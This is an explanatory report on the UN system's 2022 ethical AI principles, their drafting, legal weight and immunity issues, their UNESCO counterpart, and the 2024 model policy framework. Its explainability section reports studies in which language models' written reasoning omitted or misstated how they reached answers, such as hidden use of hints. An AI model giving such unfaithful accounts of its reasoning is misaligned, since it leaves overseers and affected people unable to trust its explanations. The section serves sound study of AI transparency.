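# The UN System's Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence

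## How the principles were drafted and endorsed

Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System sets out in ten short statements how UN organizations should handle artificial intelligence (AI). The principles cover the whole life cycle of an AI system, from research and design through purchase and use to shutdown. They apply to UN organizations, such as a relief agency that wants software to forecast food shortages or a department that buys a chatbot for its staff. They place no duty on governments or on the companies that sell AI. The heads of the UN's organizations endorsed the principles in September 2022, after about two years of work by officials from several agencies.

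### The UN system and its coordinating board

The UN system, often just called "the UN", consists of the UN itself, under the Secretary-General; funds and programmes such as the children's fund UNICEF and the World Food Programme (WFP); and specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. The UN Chief Executives Board's *FAQ* explains that the system is decentralized by design, and that its specialized bodies each have their own constitution, mandate, governing bodies and budget. WHO, for example, answers to its member states through its own assembly, and the Secretary-General cannot order it to change its rules on software.

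The Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB) brings together the heads of 31 organizations: the UN, 12 funds and programmes, 15 specialized agencies and three related organizations. It meets twice a year, chaired by the Secretary-General. Its predecessor was a standing committee set up in 1946 to supervise the UN's agreements with the specialized agencies. Two committees of senior officials do most of the CEB's preparatory work. The High-level Committee on Management (HLCM) deals with administration, including finance, staff, technology and purchasing. The AI principles came from the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), which deals with policy and programmes.

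HLCP members are senior staff authorized to take decisions on behalf of their executive heads, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Updated terms of reference of the High-level Committee on Programmes* (2021). But the committee must work within the founding instruments of each member organization and submit its products to the CEB for endorsement. An endorsed text is therefore a common position of the executive heads. Each organization, such as WHO or WFP, then determines through its own procedures whether the text becomes an internal rule.

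### From helping countries to governing the UN's own use

In 2019 the UN Chief Executives Board endorsed its first major AI text, *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map*, a plan for helping developing countries build AI capacity, with special attention to people in extreme poverty. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, coordinated the work and commissioned a contribution from the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The plan had its own ten guiding principles, nearly all about the UN's programmes for member states. The last, which came closest to a rule for the UN's own conduct, was that UN entities should follow a due process before choosing AI, so that they consider other technical solutions and use AI only where it is appropriate.

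According to a footnote in the 2019 plan, the International Monetary Fund, a CEB member, opted out of endorsing the plan, citing the scope of its mandate and its specific legal status.

The idea of guidance for the UN system itself arose a year later from work on a global text. In November 2019 UNESCO's member states had asked the agency to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and an expert group published a first draft in May 2020. HLCP met online on 29 July 2020 to agree on a joint UN contribution, drafted by a group of twelve UN agencies and offices. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020), several members wanted a bolder text, with more tangible principles and a way to settle conflicts between them. Others asked for definitions of "ethics" and "artificial intelligence". Gabriela Ramos of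 UNESCO, who moderated, answered that the UN system might have no internally accepted definition of either.

The same drafting group also put forward a paper on next steps for the UN system, which proposed system-wide internal guidance, methods for dealing with ethical questions about AI, and an inter-agency working group to continue the work. Members liked the idea of a working group but disagreed about its scope. Some wanted it to cover only AI ethics, while others wanted it to include data protection and the environment, biotechnology and neurotechnology, or digital policy as a whole.

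In October 2020, HLCP created the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body led jointly by UNESCO and ITU, with a remit covering AI in general. The UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the terms of reference that HLCP approved in March 2021. They included sharing information among UN organizations, strengthening the system's internal capacity, and cooperating on support for member states.

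### Hogenhout's proposal of March 2021

In the same month, *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021) set out what an internal framework might contain. Lambert Hogenhout, an official at the UN Secretariat, wrote it for an occasional series sponsored by the Secretariat's Office of Information and Communications Technology (OICT). The series does not necessarily give the official views of OICT or the UN, so the paper counts as one official's proposal. It matters because Hogenhout presented the draft principles to HLCP sixteen months later.

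The Secretariat was already using some AI, including Alba, a chatbot for UN personnel. Hogenhout conceded that such applications might not seem complex enough to need an ethical framework, but he expected the UN's use of AI to spread and become more complex. He listed thirteen concerns, among them systems that fail at their task, loss of privacy, discrimination, opaque decisions and the exclusion of people without access to the technology. After comparing frameworks from governments, companies and research bodies, he concluded that the UN should write its own principles and align them with the data protection principles the CEB had approved.

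His proposal had six elements, the first of which was the principles themselves. The UN would also need standard assessment methods to check a system against the principles before a project began, before deployment and periodically during use. One of his models for these was a Canadian government questionnaire of 60 questions. Architectural standards would set minimum technical requirements for systems that the UN built or bought. Development tools and methodologies would help engineers apply the principles, such as software that helps explain a model's output. Education would range from plain-language information for anyone who dealt with an AI system to detailed training for developers. For governance, each UN entity that took up the principles would have a policy, enforced through project approval, an architecture review board or the entity's existing data governance.

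Critics had accused many companies of "ethics-washing", by which Hogenhout meant paying lip service to AI ethics while changing little in their products. He thought the UN was fortunate not to have to balance ethics against commercial interests, but warned that the effort might still fail unless staff understood the principles and were committed to them. His reassurance about commercial interests seems too quick, because an agency with a tight budget and no AI specialists could neglect its principles without any commercial motive. He was more convincing elsewhere in the paper, where he advised drafters to keep in mind how hard it is to monitor and enforce compliance.

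### The UNESCO Recommendation and the draft of 2022

Meanwhile, the experts' draft of UNESCO's text went to intergovernmental negotiation in 2021. It contained four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted the final text on 23 November 2021 (UNESCO, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). States apply it voluntarily. Inter Press Service noted that the text rejects using AI for mass surveillance, although UNESCO's 193 members included countries known to practise it.

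The Recommendation is addressed mainly to states, not UN organizations. But UN organizations had helped shape it through their joint contribution of 2020, and it would have been awkward for them to urge it on governments without a common standard for their own use of AI. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of 43rd Session* (2022) shows that HLCP had the ethics of AI on its agenda again when it met in London on 31 March and 1 April 2022. Within the working group, UNESCO and OICT jointly led the team that adapted the Recommendation to the UN system, and representatives of several other UN entities worked on the draft with them.

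### The meeting of 28 July 2022

HLCP considered the draft at an online meeting on 28 July 2022, chaired by Guy Ryder, head of the International Labour Organization. Ryder began by saying that the UN system now had to demonstrate its commitment to AI ethics in practice. He added that agreeing on principles would be an achievement in itself, but that the policies that followed would be critical. The account below draws on the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2022).

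The working group's co-leads, Preetam Maloor of ITU and Clare Stark of UNESCO, spoke first. They reported on a parallel effort to write guidelines for buying AI, which they considered especially important because outside developers had built most of the AI systems that UN entities used. An agency that buys a finished product usually cannot inspect the training data or redesign the model, but it can test the product, set conditions in the contract, or decline to buy. Procurement staff therefore do much of the work of applying the principles.

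Stark and Hogenhout then presented the ten principles as an overarching framework for decisions on developing, designing, deploying and using AI. The working group also hoped for a practical gain: organizations that shared one set of principles would find it easier to exchange data and to collaborate on AI systems. To put the principles into operation, the presenters recommended action in four areas:

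- training and awareness-raising for staff;
- technical standards for the development of AI;
- policies, guidance and oversight mechanisms, together with human rights due diligence, the process by which an organization finds and addresses harm that its activities may do to human rights;
- assessment frameworks to verify whether a given AI technology complies with the principles.

Apart from development tools, these are the elements Hogenhout wanted to build around the principles in 2021. None was ready when HLCP decided.

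Members supported the draft, and most of their requests concerned how to put it into practice. Some called for legal and robust accountability mechanisms, and the committee discussed at what point enforcement action would be appropriate. Members also called for mechanisms to monitor implementation, raised the need for funding, and suggested practical guidance for particular sectors, because a text that covers both peacekeeping and statistics has to be general. One proposal was pre-deployment certification, which would require a system to pass a check before an organization used it. Other concerns were "black-box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, and the use of AI in surveillance and conflict.

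Stark and Hogenhout also agreed that no single definition of AI existed. The draft explained how it used the term, with a reference to the UNESCO Recommendation, and allowed for the meaning to change with the technology. They promised follow-up guidance and acknowledged that financing was an important question. The report records no reply from them on enforcement or monitoring. HLCP approved sending the draft to the CEB, provided the co-leads first incorporated the members' comments.

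### Four dates and two verbs

Sources give several dates for the principles, the earliest being the approval on 28 July. An advance version of the text is dated 20 September 2022. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also places the CEB's endorsement in September, but gives no day. The UN Digital Library's record of the UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of deliberations* (2022) lists the four-page official document under the symbol CEB/2022/2/Add.1 and dates it 27 October 2022.

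The UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of Deliberations* (2023) lists the principles among papers that members endorsed electronically, outside the executive heads' session of 27 and 28 October in Manhasset, New York. The UN then issued the text as an addendum to the summary of that session and dated it 27 October, the session's first day.

Sources also differ on whether the principles were "adopted" or "endorsed". On 21 September 2022, WFP (2022) announced that "the UN adopted" them. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-fourth session* (2022), which covers a meeting in Paris on 29 and 30 September, contains both words. Inger Andersen, the committee's new chair, called the principles "recently adopted" in her opening remarks. Ramos, who chaired the meeting in Andersen's absence, used the formal terms, saying that HLCP had approved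 the principles and the CEB had endorsed them.

Calling the principles "adopted" is harmless in most contexts, but here it can suggest that member states approved them, as UNESCO's member states did when they voted to adopt its Recommendation. Only executive heads attend the CEB, so the principles have the backing of the people who run the organizations but not of the governing bodies they answer to.

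HLCP also discussed the July requests at its Paris meeting. Members again suggested a mechanism for monitoring and evaluation, and asked for help for smaller entities that lacked the capacity to apply the principles. Stark told them that the first step was for each entity to turn the principles into internal policy; the Secretariat had started, but the process would take time. In its conclusions, the committee "encouraged" UN entities to implement the principles and asked the working group to remain a place for exchanging information and collaborating on policies, standards, assessments and training. It did not set up a monitoring mechanism or give the entities a deadline.

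## What the ten principles require

The text that the committee encouraged UN entities to implement is short, with a few numbered paragraphs on terms and scope and a few sentences on each of the ten principles. The advance version and the official document differ in wording, and two of the differences matter for what an organization owes the people its systems affect.

### Scope and terms

The principles rely on the definition of AI systems in UNESCO's Recommendation (2021), which describes them as systems that process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically through some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. Veber (2024), in *International Organizations and AI-Supported Humanitarian Aid*, calls this arguably the most authoritative definition. It easily covers a chatbot or a model that forecasts harvests. A fixed formula that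 scores households for aid is harder to place, since it predicts need but does not learn. An agency could leave such a formula outside its AI rules, although a wrong score would hurt a family as much as the same error by an AI system.

HLCP members asked in 2020 what "ethics" meant. The Recommendation treats it as systematic reflection on the known and unknown effects of AI, guided by human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm. This gives societies a basis to accept or reject a technology, so an ethical review in this sense can end in a decision not to use AI.

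According to UNESCO, the life cycle that the principles cover also includes trade, financing and maintenance. An organization that buys its software has duties from before it signs a contract until it switches the system off.

### Principles 1 to 6: harm, necessity, fairness and data

The do-no-harm principle covers harm to individuals and groups, and to their social, cultural, economic, natural and political environments. An organization should respect human rights at every stage and monitor a system's intended and unintended effects. Monitoring has to continue after launch, because a chatbot's correct advice on asylum procedures may become harmful when a government changes its rules.

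Under the principle of defined purpose, necessity and proportionality, an organization should be able to justify both its use of AI and its choice of a particular AI method. The aim has to be legitimate and fall within the organization's mandate and rules. The method should suit the context and go no further than is necessary and proportionate. In human rights law, a method is usually considered necessary if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim, and proportionate if its benefit outweighs the intrusion that remains.

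Veber describes a refugee camp in Jordan where 76,000 Syrians could buy food with an eye scan instead of cash, vouchers or e-cards. To justify such a system under this principle, an agency would have to show what the scan achieves that a card does not, then weigh that benefit against the danger of holding biometric records of people who have fled their government.

Under the safety and security principle, organizations should identify and reduce risks throughout the life cycle, and prevent harm where possible. UNESCO's version is more ambitious because it includes eliminating such risks. Under the fairness principle, organizations should aim for a just distribution of the benefits, risks and costs of AI, and prevent bias, discrimination and stigmatization. A speech-recognition tool that fails in a minority language would raise a question under this principle even if nobody intended to exclude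 that language's speakers. AI systems should also not deceive people or unjustifiably restrict their freedoms.

Under the sustainability principle, organizations should continuously assess the environmental, economic and social impact of AI and address adverse effects, including those on future generations. An agency that rents access to a model will struggle to do this unless the supplier discloses how much energy the model uses.

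The wording is firmer on privacy, which organizations "must" respect, protect and promote. They should also have data protection and data governance arrangements in line with the UN's 2018 Personal Data Protection and Privacy Principles. Veber describes those principles as non-binding, so the firmer wording is still tied to a voluntary standard.

### Principles 7 to 10: oversight, explanation, accountability and consultation

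In the advance version of the principle of human autonomy and oversight, AI systems should not "overrule" people's freedom and autonomy. In the official text, they should not "impinge on" them. The official wording protects more. A system overrules people when it sets aside a choice they have made, but it can impinge on their autonomy with much less, for instance by showing a caseworker only three of eight available options.

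Human oversight must include the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, decide when and how to use it in a particular situation, and override its decisions. Because the principle requires this ability, formal authority to intervene should not be enough. For example, a staff member who is allowed to reject a recommendation, but has forty seconds for each case and cannot open the file, does not have the ability to override it.

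The best-known rule in the text is that UN organizations generally must not let AI systems make life and death decisions or other decisions that affect fundamental human rights. Few UN organizations make life and death decisions in the military sense, but many decide who receives food, shelter or protection, so the part about fundamental rights matters more in their daily work.

The transparency and explainability principle applies to the AI systems an organization uses and the decisions it makes with them. It requires the organization to tell people when AI has made or informed a decision that may affect their rights, freedoms, entitlements, services or benefits, even if a human made the final decision. People should also have access to the reasons for the decision and the logic behind it, in a form they can understand.

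The two versions differ on how informed people should be. The advance text says "meaningfully informed", while the official text says "fully informed", the phrase that UNESCO uses. An organization could give people so much technical detail that they learn nothing useful, even though "fully" sounds like the higher standard. The requirement that people can understand the information prevents the worst of this. An organization would be wise to meet both standards.

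Under the accountability principle, organizations should have oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence mechanisms, and should protect whistle-blowers. They should assign ethical and legal responsibility for AI-based decisions to people or legal entities rather than to the software. They should also investigate harm and take "appropriate action", but the principle does not specify who investigates, how quickly, or whether the injured person receives anything. UNESCO's Recommendation is more specific. It calls for effective remedy against discrimination, and for letting people make submissions to a staff member who can review and correct a decision.

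The last principle, on inclusion and participation, asks organizations to promote gender equality and to consult affected communities. This is demanding mainly because consultation should begin while the organization is defining the system's purpose, and continue as it identifies risks and chooses safeguards. For a purchased system, that means talking to refugees or aid recipients before writing the tender, when there is no product to show them. These people may also hesitate to criticize an agency that feeds them. Veber raises a similar problem with consent to data collection, which is rarely freely given when refusal may mean going without aid. Consultation also does not give communities the power to veto a system.

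### How binding the text is

Most of the duties use "should". "Must" appears in the provisions on privacy, on what human oversight has to include, and on decisions about life, death and fundamental rights. UN lawyers take such choices seriously. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, recently debated similar wording. *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Fife, 2026) reports that the Commission's drafting committee kept "should" in one guideline because the guidelines are recommendations, but used "shall" in another that drew on existing treaty obligations.

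If "must" is read in the same way, it marks the points where the AI principles leave organizations the least discretion. It cannot make the text binding, because an endorsement by executive heads is not a treaty. The strongest "must" also comes with the words "as a rule", which allow exceptions without specifying who may grant them or on what grounds. An organization that wants a firm prohibition has to write one into its own policy.

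Under paragraph 6, all UN system entities are to implement the principles within their own mandates and rules, and without prejudice to their privileges and immunities. If a principle conflicts with an agency's governing instruments, the instruments prevail. Staff who ignore a principle breach their duty only if their organization has made that principle an internal rule. Veber calls the principles the key framework for AI within the UN, but found in 2024 that the specialized agencies had not yet adopted AI provisions of their own.

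### What immunity means for an injured person

Privileges exempt an organization from parts of national law, such as taxes and customs duties. Immunities protect it from legal proceedings and enforcement. If a UN agency's software wrongly marks a refugee's registration as a duplicate and her family loses its food ration, she cannot successfully sue the agency in a national court unless it waives its immunity. A data protection authority cannot enforce a fine against the agency either. UN archives are also inviolable, so no judge can compel the agency to hand over records that would show what the software did.

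Veber argues that immunity also blocks enforcement of the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act, even where an agency's activities fall within their scope. How the EU's Court of Justice would rule is somewhat uncertain, because in other cases it has given European fundamental rights precedence over international obligations. EU law still puts indirect pressure on UN agencies, because organizations in the EU that send personal data to an agency must ensure that it will protect the data. The UN has objected to this and urged the EU to clarify that the data protection regulation applies neither to UN organizations nor to private companies that process data for them. On that view, the refugee could not use the regulation against the software supplier either.

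In *Waite and Kennedy*, the European Court of Human Rights called immunity essential for protecting international organizations from "unilateral interference by individual governments". Several governments have asked the UN refugee agency for biometric data on refugees, and without immunity they could try to obtain the data through their own courts.

The UN's immunity hurts people with justified complaints. Ferstman, in *Reparations for Mass Torts involving the United Nations*, writes that people harmed by the UN's negligence have no competent court and no adequate internal mechanism. Boon, in *The United Nations as Good Samaritan*, finds a conflict between immunity and the right to a remedy in the cases over cholera in Haiti, lead poisoning in Kosovo and the Srebrenica massacre. None of these cases concerned AI, but a person harmed by an agency's software would face the same barrier.

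*Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025) records warnings from several government delegations that immunity may lead to a denial of justice. Section 29 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations partly addresses this problem by obliging the UN to provide appropriate ways of settling disputes over contracts and other disputes "of a private law character". It is debatable whether losing a food ration belongs in that category, and the agency would make the first judgment.

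The drafting committee's text of May 2026 goes further. According to Fife, it covers disputes with private parties more generally and calls for wider access to courts or "reasonable alternative means", such as arbitration or tribunals. Those means would have to be effective and not arbitrary. But the guidelines would uphold immunity and remain recommendations. The agency's own complaints procedure is therefore likely to matter most for the refugee in the example, and the principles do not describe one.

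### Changes from the UNESCO Recommendation

The UN System's Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence split one of UNESCO's ten principles in two and omit another, so the two lists do not match one to one.

| UNESCO principle | Counterpart for UN organizations | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Do no harm; defined purpose, necessity and proportionality | Two principles instead of one; aims tied to each organization's mandate |
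| Safety and security | Safety and security | Reduction of risks instead of their elimination |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | No duties for states on digital divides; no mention of remedy |
| Sustainability | Sustainability | Explicit mention of future generations |
| Right to privacy, and data protection | Right to privacy, data protection and data governance | Link to the UN's own privacy principles |
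| Human oversight and determination | Human autonomy and oversight | Firmer and wider rule on decisions left to AI |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Wider duty to inform; no review by a designated official |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Duty to investigate harm |
| Awareness and literacy | None | Omitted |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | Inclusion and participation | Focus on consulting affected communities |

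Many of the UN version's omissions from UNESCO's text are natural. It leaves out public education and rural internet access, for example, which are tasks for governments, UNESCO's main audience. The UN version is stricter on life and death decisions, because UNESCO wrote "should not" and did not apply that sentence to other decisions about fundamental rights, as the UN version does.

It is harder to explain why the ten principles omit the statement in UNESCO's Recommendation that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". HLCP members had raised surveillance in July 2022. An agency could still conclude that a surveillance system fails the tests of harm, necessity and privacy, but it would have to argue the case each time. An official under pressure from a host government would find a flat prohibition easier to defend. UN organizations are unlikely to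 give citizens social scores, but some hold biometric data on very large numbers of people, so mass surveillance is not a remote concern for them.

Petru Dumitriu, a former member of the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, compared the UN principles with UNESCO's in Diplo's *Ethics and AI*, under the heading "new wine in old bottles". He singled out do no harm, sustainability, and human autonomy and oversight as different in both wording and content, and quoted them without much comment. The case is strongest for human oversight and weaker for sustainability, since UNESCO also calls for continuous assessment and mentions future generations elsewhere in its text. He does not mention that the UN principles omit UNESCO's sentence on surveillance and have weaker provisions on remedy, differences that matter more to someone harmed by an AI system.

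Dumitriu's complaint in the same article, "No binding rules", refers to General Assembly resolution 78/265 of March 2024, not to the UN principles. The resolution addresses AI in the world at large and excludes military uses.

### Can a large language model be explainable?

The explainability principle requires that humans be able to understand and trace an AI system's decisions. This is feasible when the system follows a short list of written rules. But a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, produces text by calculating with billions of numbers learned from data, so reading its code doesn't reveal why it called one applicant's story credible and another's doubtful.

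On a strict reading, the organization has to know which factors actually led the model to its answer. On a looser reading, people only need to be able to reconstruct the process around the model: which documents it received, which version produced the output, who checked it and on what grounds the organization acted. UNESCO's text supports the looser reading because it says the level of explainability should be appropriate to the context and impact. The UN principle omits that qualification.

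Asking a model for its reasons may not be enough to meet the strict reading. Many models write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text is not a sufficient explanation without further checks. The paper calls an explanation faithful if it identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. A faithful explanation need not report every internal calculation, so the strict reading does not have to require something impossible.

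Experiments show that a model's written reasons can omit or misstate how it reached its answer. In one that Barez and colleagues review, researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations. In another, researchers slipped an answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using such hints about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying digits, but researchers who examined its internal workings found that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table.

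These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. Still, an agency would need positive evidence, beyond fluent prose, that a newer model's reasons are faithful.

Mechanistic interpretability offers a more direct route by trying to identify the calculations inside a model that cause its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports successes, but mostly with small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, which are still far from the reasoning of the most advanced systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that explanations are often incomplete, and that most current methods for tracing a model's internal pathways explain only a specific token (a word or part of a word). It calls these limitations "open challenges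 but not fundamental barriers", which is encouraging for researchers but of little help to an agency that must explain a refusal before these problems are solved.

Dumitriu (2026) notes in *The emergence of international norms on AI ethics* that the UN has no capacity of its own to develop AI tools. That may be too sweeping for small tools, but it is fair for the largest language models. A UN agency that buys a closed model normally cannot see its internal calculations, so it has to test the model from outside, for example by changing only the nationality in an application and checking whether the answer changes. Such tests can expose a hidden influence on the model's answers, but they cannot rule out all others.

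On the strict reading, no current large language model can be relied on to meet the requirement when it makes decisions about people. The looser reading is reasonable for drafting a translation or searching an archive, where little depends on why the model chose one phrase over another. It is much less convincing for decisions on aid or protection, because the same principle requires that people be given the reasons, and a record of who approved the output does not contain those reasons. An agency could let the model sort or summarize documents and have a caseworker decide using published criteria. The reasons would then be the caseworker's own, provided the caseworker reads the file and not only the summary.

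## The 2024 framework for agency AI policies

Organizations need procedures and trained staff to follow the ten principles, which a four-page text cannot supply. Paragraph 7 of the principles lists the work that should come next: a framework for assessing AI systems ethically, revised internal policies, arrangements for governance and risk management, training, and pilot projects. Because the UN system drew up this list for itself, it is a fair standard for judging what followed. The main common text came two years later and is an optional guide to writing an AI policy.

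### From Copenhagen to Bern

On 4 October 2023, the committees on programmes and on management met in Copenhagen to discuss AI (UN Chief Executives Board, *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session*, 2023). A week later, UN procurement officials heard that the session would lead to two products (UN Chief Executives Board, 2023). One was a white paper on global AI governance, written by the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, and the other was a framework for the UN's own use of AI.

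The UN's High-Level Committee on Management (HLCM) set up a task force. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Terms of Reference* (2024) named three leaders: Kelly Clements, the deputy head of the refugee agency UNHCR; Guoqi Wu of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD); and Bernardo Mariano Junior, the Secretariat's chief information technology officer. The task force had until the autumn. One subgroup was to write a model policy, and this had priority. Another was to find ways to pool technical staff and knowledge, including a possible generative AI platform for the whole system.

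The Copenhagen session had called for a "system-wide normative and operational framework". By January 2024, the aim in the terms of reference was "normative guidance/model policy", which was more modest because agencies can choose not to follow guidance.

HLCM adopted the result in Bern in October 2024. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Management at its forty-eighth session* (2024) calls it a "Framework for a Model Policy", which each organization can adapt when writing its own AI rules. Michael Ibach of the UN Secretariat and Sarah Dwidar of the International Organization for Migration (IOM) presented the framework as an application of the ten principles.

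### How the framework works

An organization that follows the framework first decides who is accountable for its use of AI. Ibach and Dwidar called for "cross-functional accountability", in which technology staff share responsibility with other departments. This makes sense because a software engineer may not know how a mistaken score affects a family, and an aid worker may not know why the software produced it. But sharing responsibility can leave each department expecting another to act, so the framework also calls for named risk owners, officials who must each deal with a specific risk.

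The next step is an AI impact assessment, a written review of what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The organization reviews the assessment at least every 24 months. That is a long interval for AI software, since a supplier may replace the model behind a product several times in two years. A careful agency would also review the assessment whenever the model, the data or the purpose changes.

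The assessment results in one of four risk levels, from low to very high, and each level comes with guidance on reducing the risks and on monitoring. The levels allow reviewers to spend more time on riskier systems. If every translation tool had to pass the same review as a system that screens asylum claims, reviewers would be too busy to examine either properly.

The level should depend on the use as well as the technology, because the same language model can draft an invitation or assess a refugee's story. The ten principles suggest asking whether the system affects anyone's rights or access to services, how serious and reversible an error would be, how many people the error would reach, and whether staff can realistically catch it. In Bern, many HLCM members also wanted assessments to cover risks to particular groups as well as general risks, since bias in an AI system could perpetuate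 inequality in recruitment and other decisions.

The people who test a system should be independent of those who developed it, because developers tend to test for the failures they thought of while building and may have a deadline to meet. For a purchased product, the supplier's own test results are therefore not enough. The organization also keeps records that let an auditor reconstruct what the system did, provides a way to complain, and can suspend a system during an investigation.

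The complaints procedure and the power to suspend partly fill the gap the principles leave for people harmed by a system. They matter more at the UN than they would at a company because the UN has legal immunity.

### A hypothetical example with two tools

Suppose an aid agency wants to introduce two AI tools. One summarizes the published notes of public meetings. The other is trained on past surveys to predict which households are poorest, and ranks them for food aid. The framework lets each organization adapt its policy to its own work, so the levels and duties in this table are one reasonable way to apply it.

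| Step | Summaries of public meeting notes | Ranking of households for aid |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A summary misreports what a speaker said | A family in need receives no food |
| Risk level | Low | High, or very high if staff seldom depart from the ranking |
| Impact assessment | Brief | Detailed, with consultation of the households |
| Risk owner | Head of the unit that circulates the summaries | Head of the aid programme |
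| Testing | Colleagues compare some summaries with the notes | Independent testers compare the ranking with visits to homes |
| Records | Notes and model version | Data, model version, score, final decision and reasons for each household |
| Complaints | A request for a correction | A prompt review by someone who can restore the aid |
| Suspension | Staff read the notes themselves | The agency needs another way to select households |

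The last row shows that some tools are harder to suspend than others. Turning off the summarizing tool slows the staff down a little, but turning off the ranking tool during a food distribution could delay aid for everyone. The power to suspend the ranking tool is therefore of little use unless the agency has prepared a substitute. An agency that dismissed its survey staff when it bought the software might keep a faulty system running because it had no alternative.

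The testing also differs in that it has to measure errors by group. Suppose the agency can feed 3,000 households, and visits identify the 3,000 in greatest need. The tool puts 2,700 of them above the cut-off and misses 300, an error rate of 10%. Of the 3,000, 400 belong to a language minority whose members answered the old surveys less often, and 200 of the missed households are among them. The tool therefore misses half of the neediest minority households and about 4% of the others. Only a test that reports results by group would reveal this difference, so the HLCM members were right to ask for such assessments.

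A low risk level should not be permanent either. If staff began to use the summarizing tool on confidential interviews with refugees, its risk would rise sharply even though the software was the same. The agency's policy must therefore require staff to report new uses, because the original assessment would no longer match how the tool is used.

### Should the framework be mandatory?

HLCM members recognized the framework as a "non-mandatory guide" for organizations writing their own policies. The executive summary of the same UN Chief Executives Board report describes it as providing "minimum standards, such as mandatory risk assessments". These descriptions can both be true if organizations are free not to adopt the framework but must meet certain minimum standards if they do. The standards would then give weak protection to the people affected by an organization's AI systems, because the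 organization could decline them.

Leaving organizations some freedom makes sense because their work differs. The Universal Postal Union, which hosted the Bern meeting, deals with mail between countries, while WFP decides who receives food. A single detailed policy would be too demanding for the postal union or too weak for WFP. A committee of administrators also cannot override an organization's own rules. Its members could agree on a guide within a year, and they asked for regular updates to keep pace with the technology.

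These reasons are less persuasive for the basic duties. It is hard to think of a mandate under which an agency should not assess a high-risk system before using it, or name an official responsible for it. A refugee may register with one agency and receive food from another, and has no reason to expect weaker safeguards from the second. The optional approach also favours organizations that already have lawyers and data specialists. A small agency with neither most needs a common standard and is the most likely to put off writing a policy.

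Distinct mandates also do not explain why HLCM asked for so little information. In its conclusions, the committee set no deadline for agency policies and did not ask organizations to report whether they had written one. It could have asked each organization either to apply the basic duties or to explain publicly why it did not. This would have left each organization's authority intact and shown outsiders where the gaps were. The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), a body of independent inspectors who examine management across the UN system, now has a similar rule. It requires organizations to explain why they reject a recommendation or consider it irrelevant, according to its *Report of the Joint Inspection Unit for 2025* (2026).

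### How much AI the UN uses

The number of AI projects grew quickly while these texts were under discussion. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) counts 729 projects, up from 406 a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from fuller reporting, because six of the 53 entities contributed for the first time. The contributors outnumber the CEB's 31 members because parts of the UN itself, such as the Secretariat's technology office, report separately.

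HLCM's task force compiled its own catalogue of more than 700 initiatives. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) divides them into uses of AI, such as analysing documents and satellite data, and other activities, such as research papers, training courses and competitions, so not all of them are working systems. A course on AI for officials poses few of the dangers of using AI to rank households, so a count by risk level would be far more useful to anyone concerned about harm.

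Tight budgets make AI more attractive. Smith (2026), in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*, reports that agencies were stepping up their AI efforts as their funding shrank. The same cuts make it harder to pay for independent testers and staff who can review complaints.

### What was delivered

The UN system did best against paragraph 7 on policies, governance and risk management, because the model policy framework covers all three. The framework provides a text that each organization must still adapt.

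The result for ethical assessment is more mixed. The framework calls for impact assessments, and the 2024 report on operational use adds PRISM, a questionnaire from a group of UN technology specialists for evaluating and prioritizing possible uses of AI, and the World Intellectual Property Organization's (WIPO) risk criteria for commercial AI products. These can help an agency choose a project or a product. But a questionnaire for setting priorities has a different purpose from the assessment that HLCP heard about in 2022, which was meant to verify whether a given technology complied with the principles.

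UN organizations offer many courses on AI, but common training for staff was still at an early stage three years after the endorsement. In October 2025 the leaders of the inter-agency working group offered to support training for UN staff, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025). Many projects could have served as pilots for the principles, but a pilot would have to test whether a system follows them and publish the result. According to the foreword to ITU's report, ethics, human rights and inclusion "anchor every initiative", but the 729 projects lack the tests needed to support that claim.

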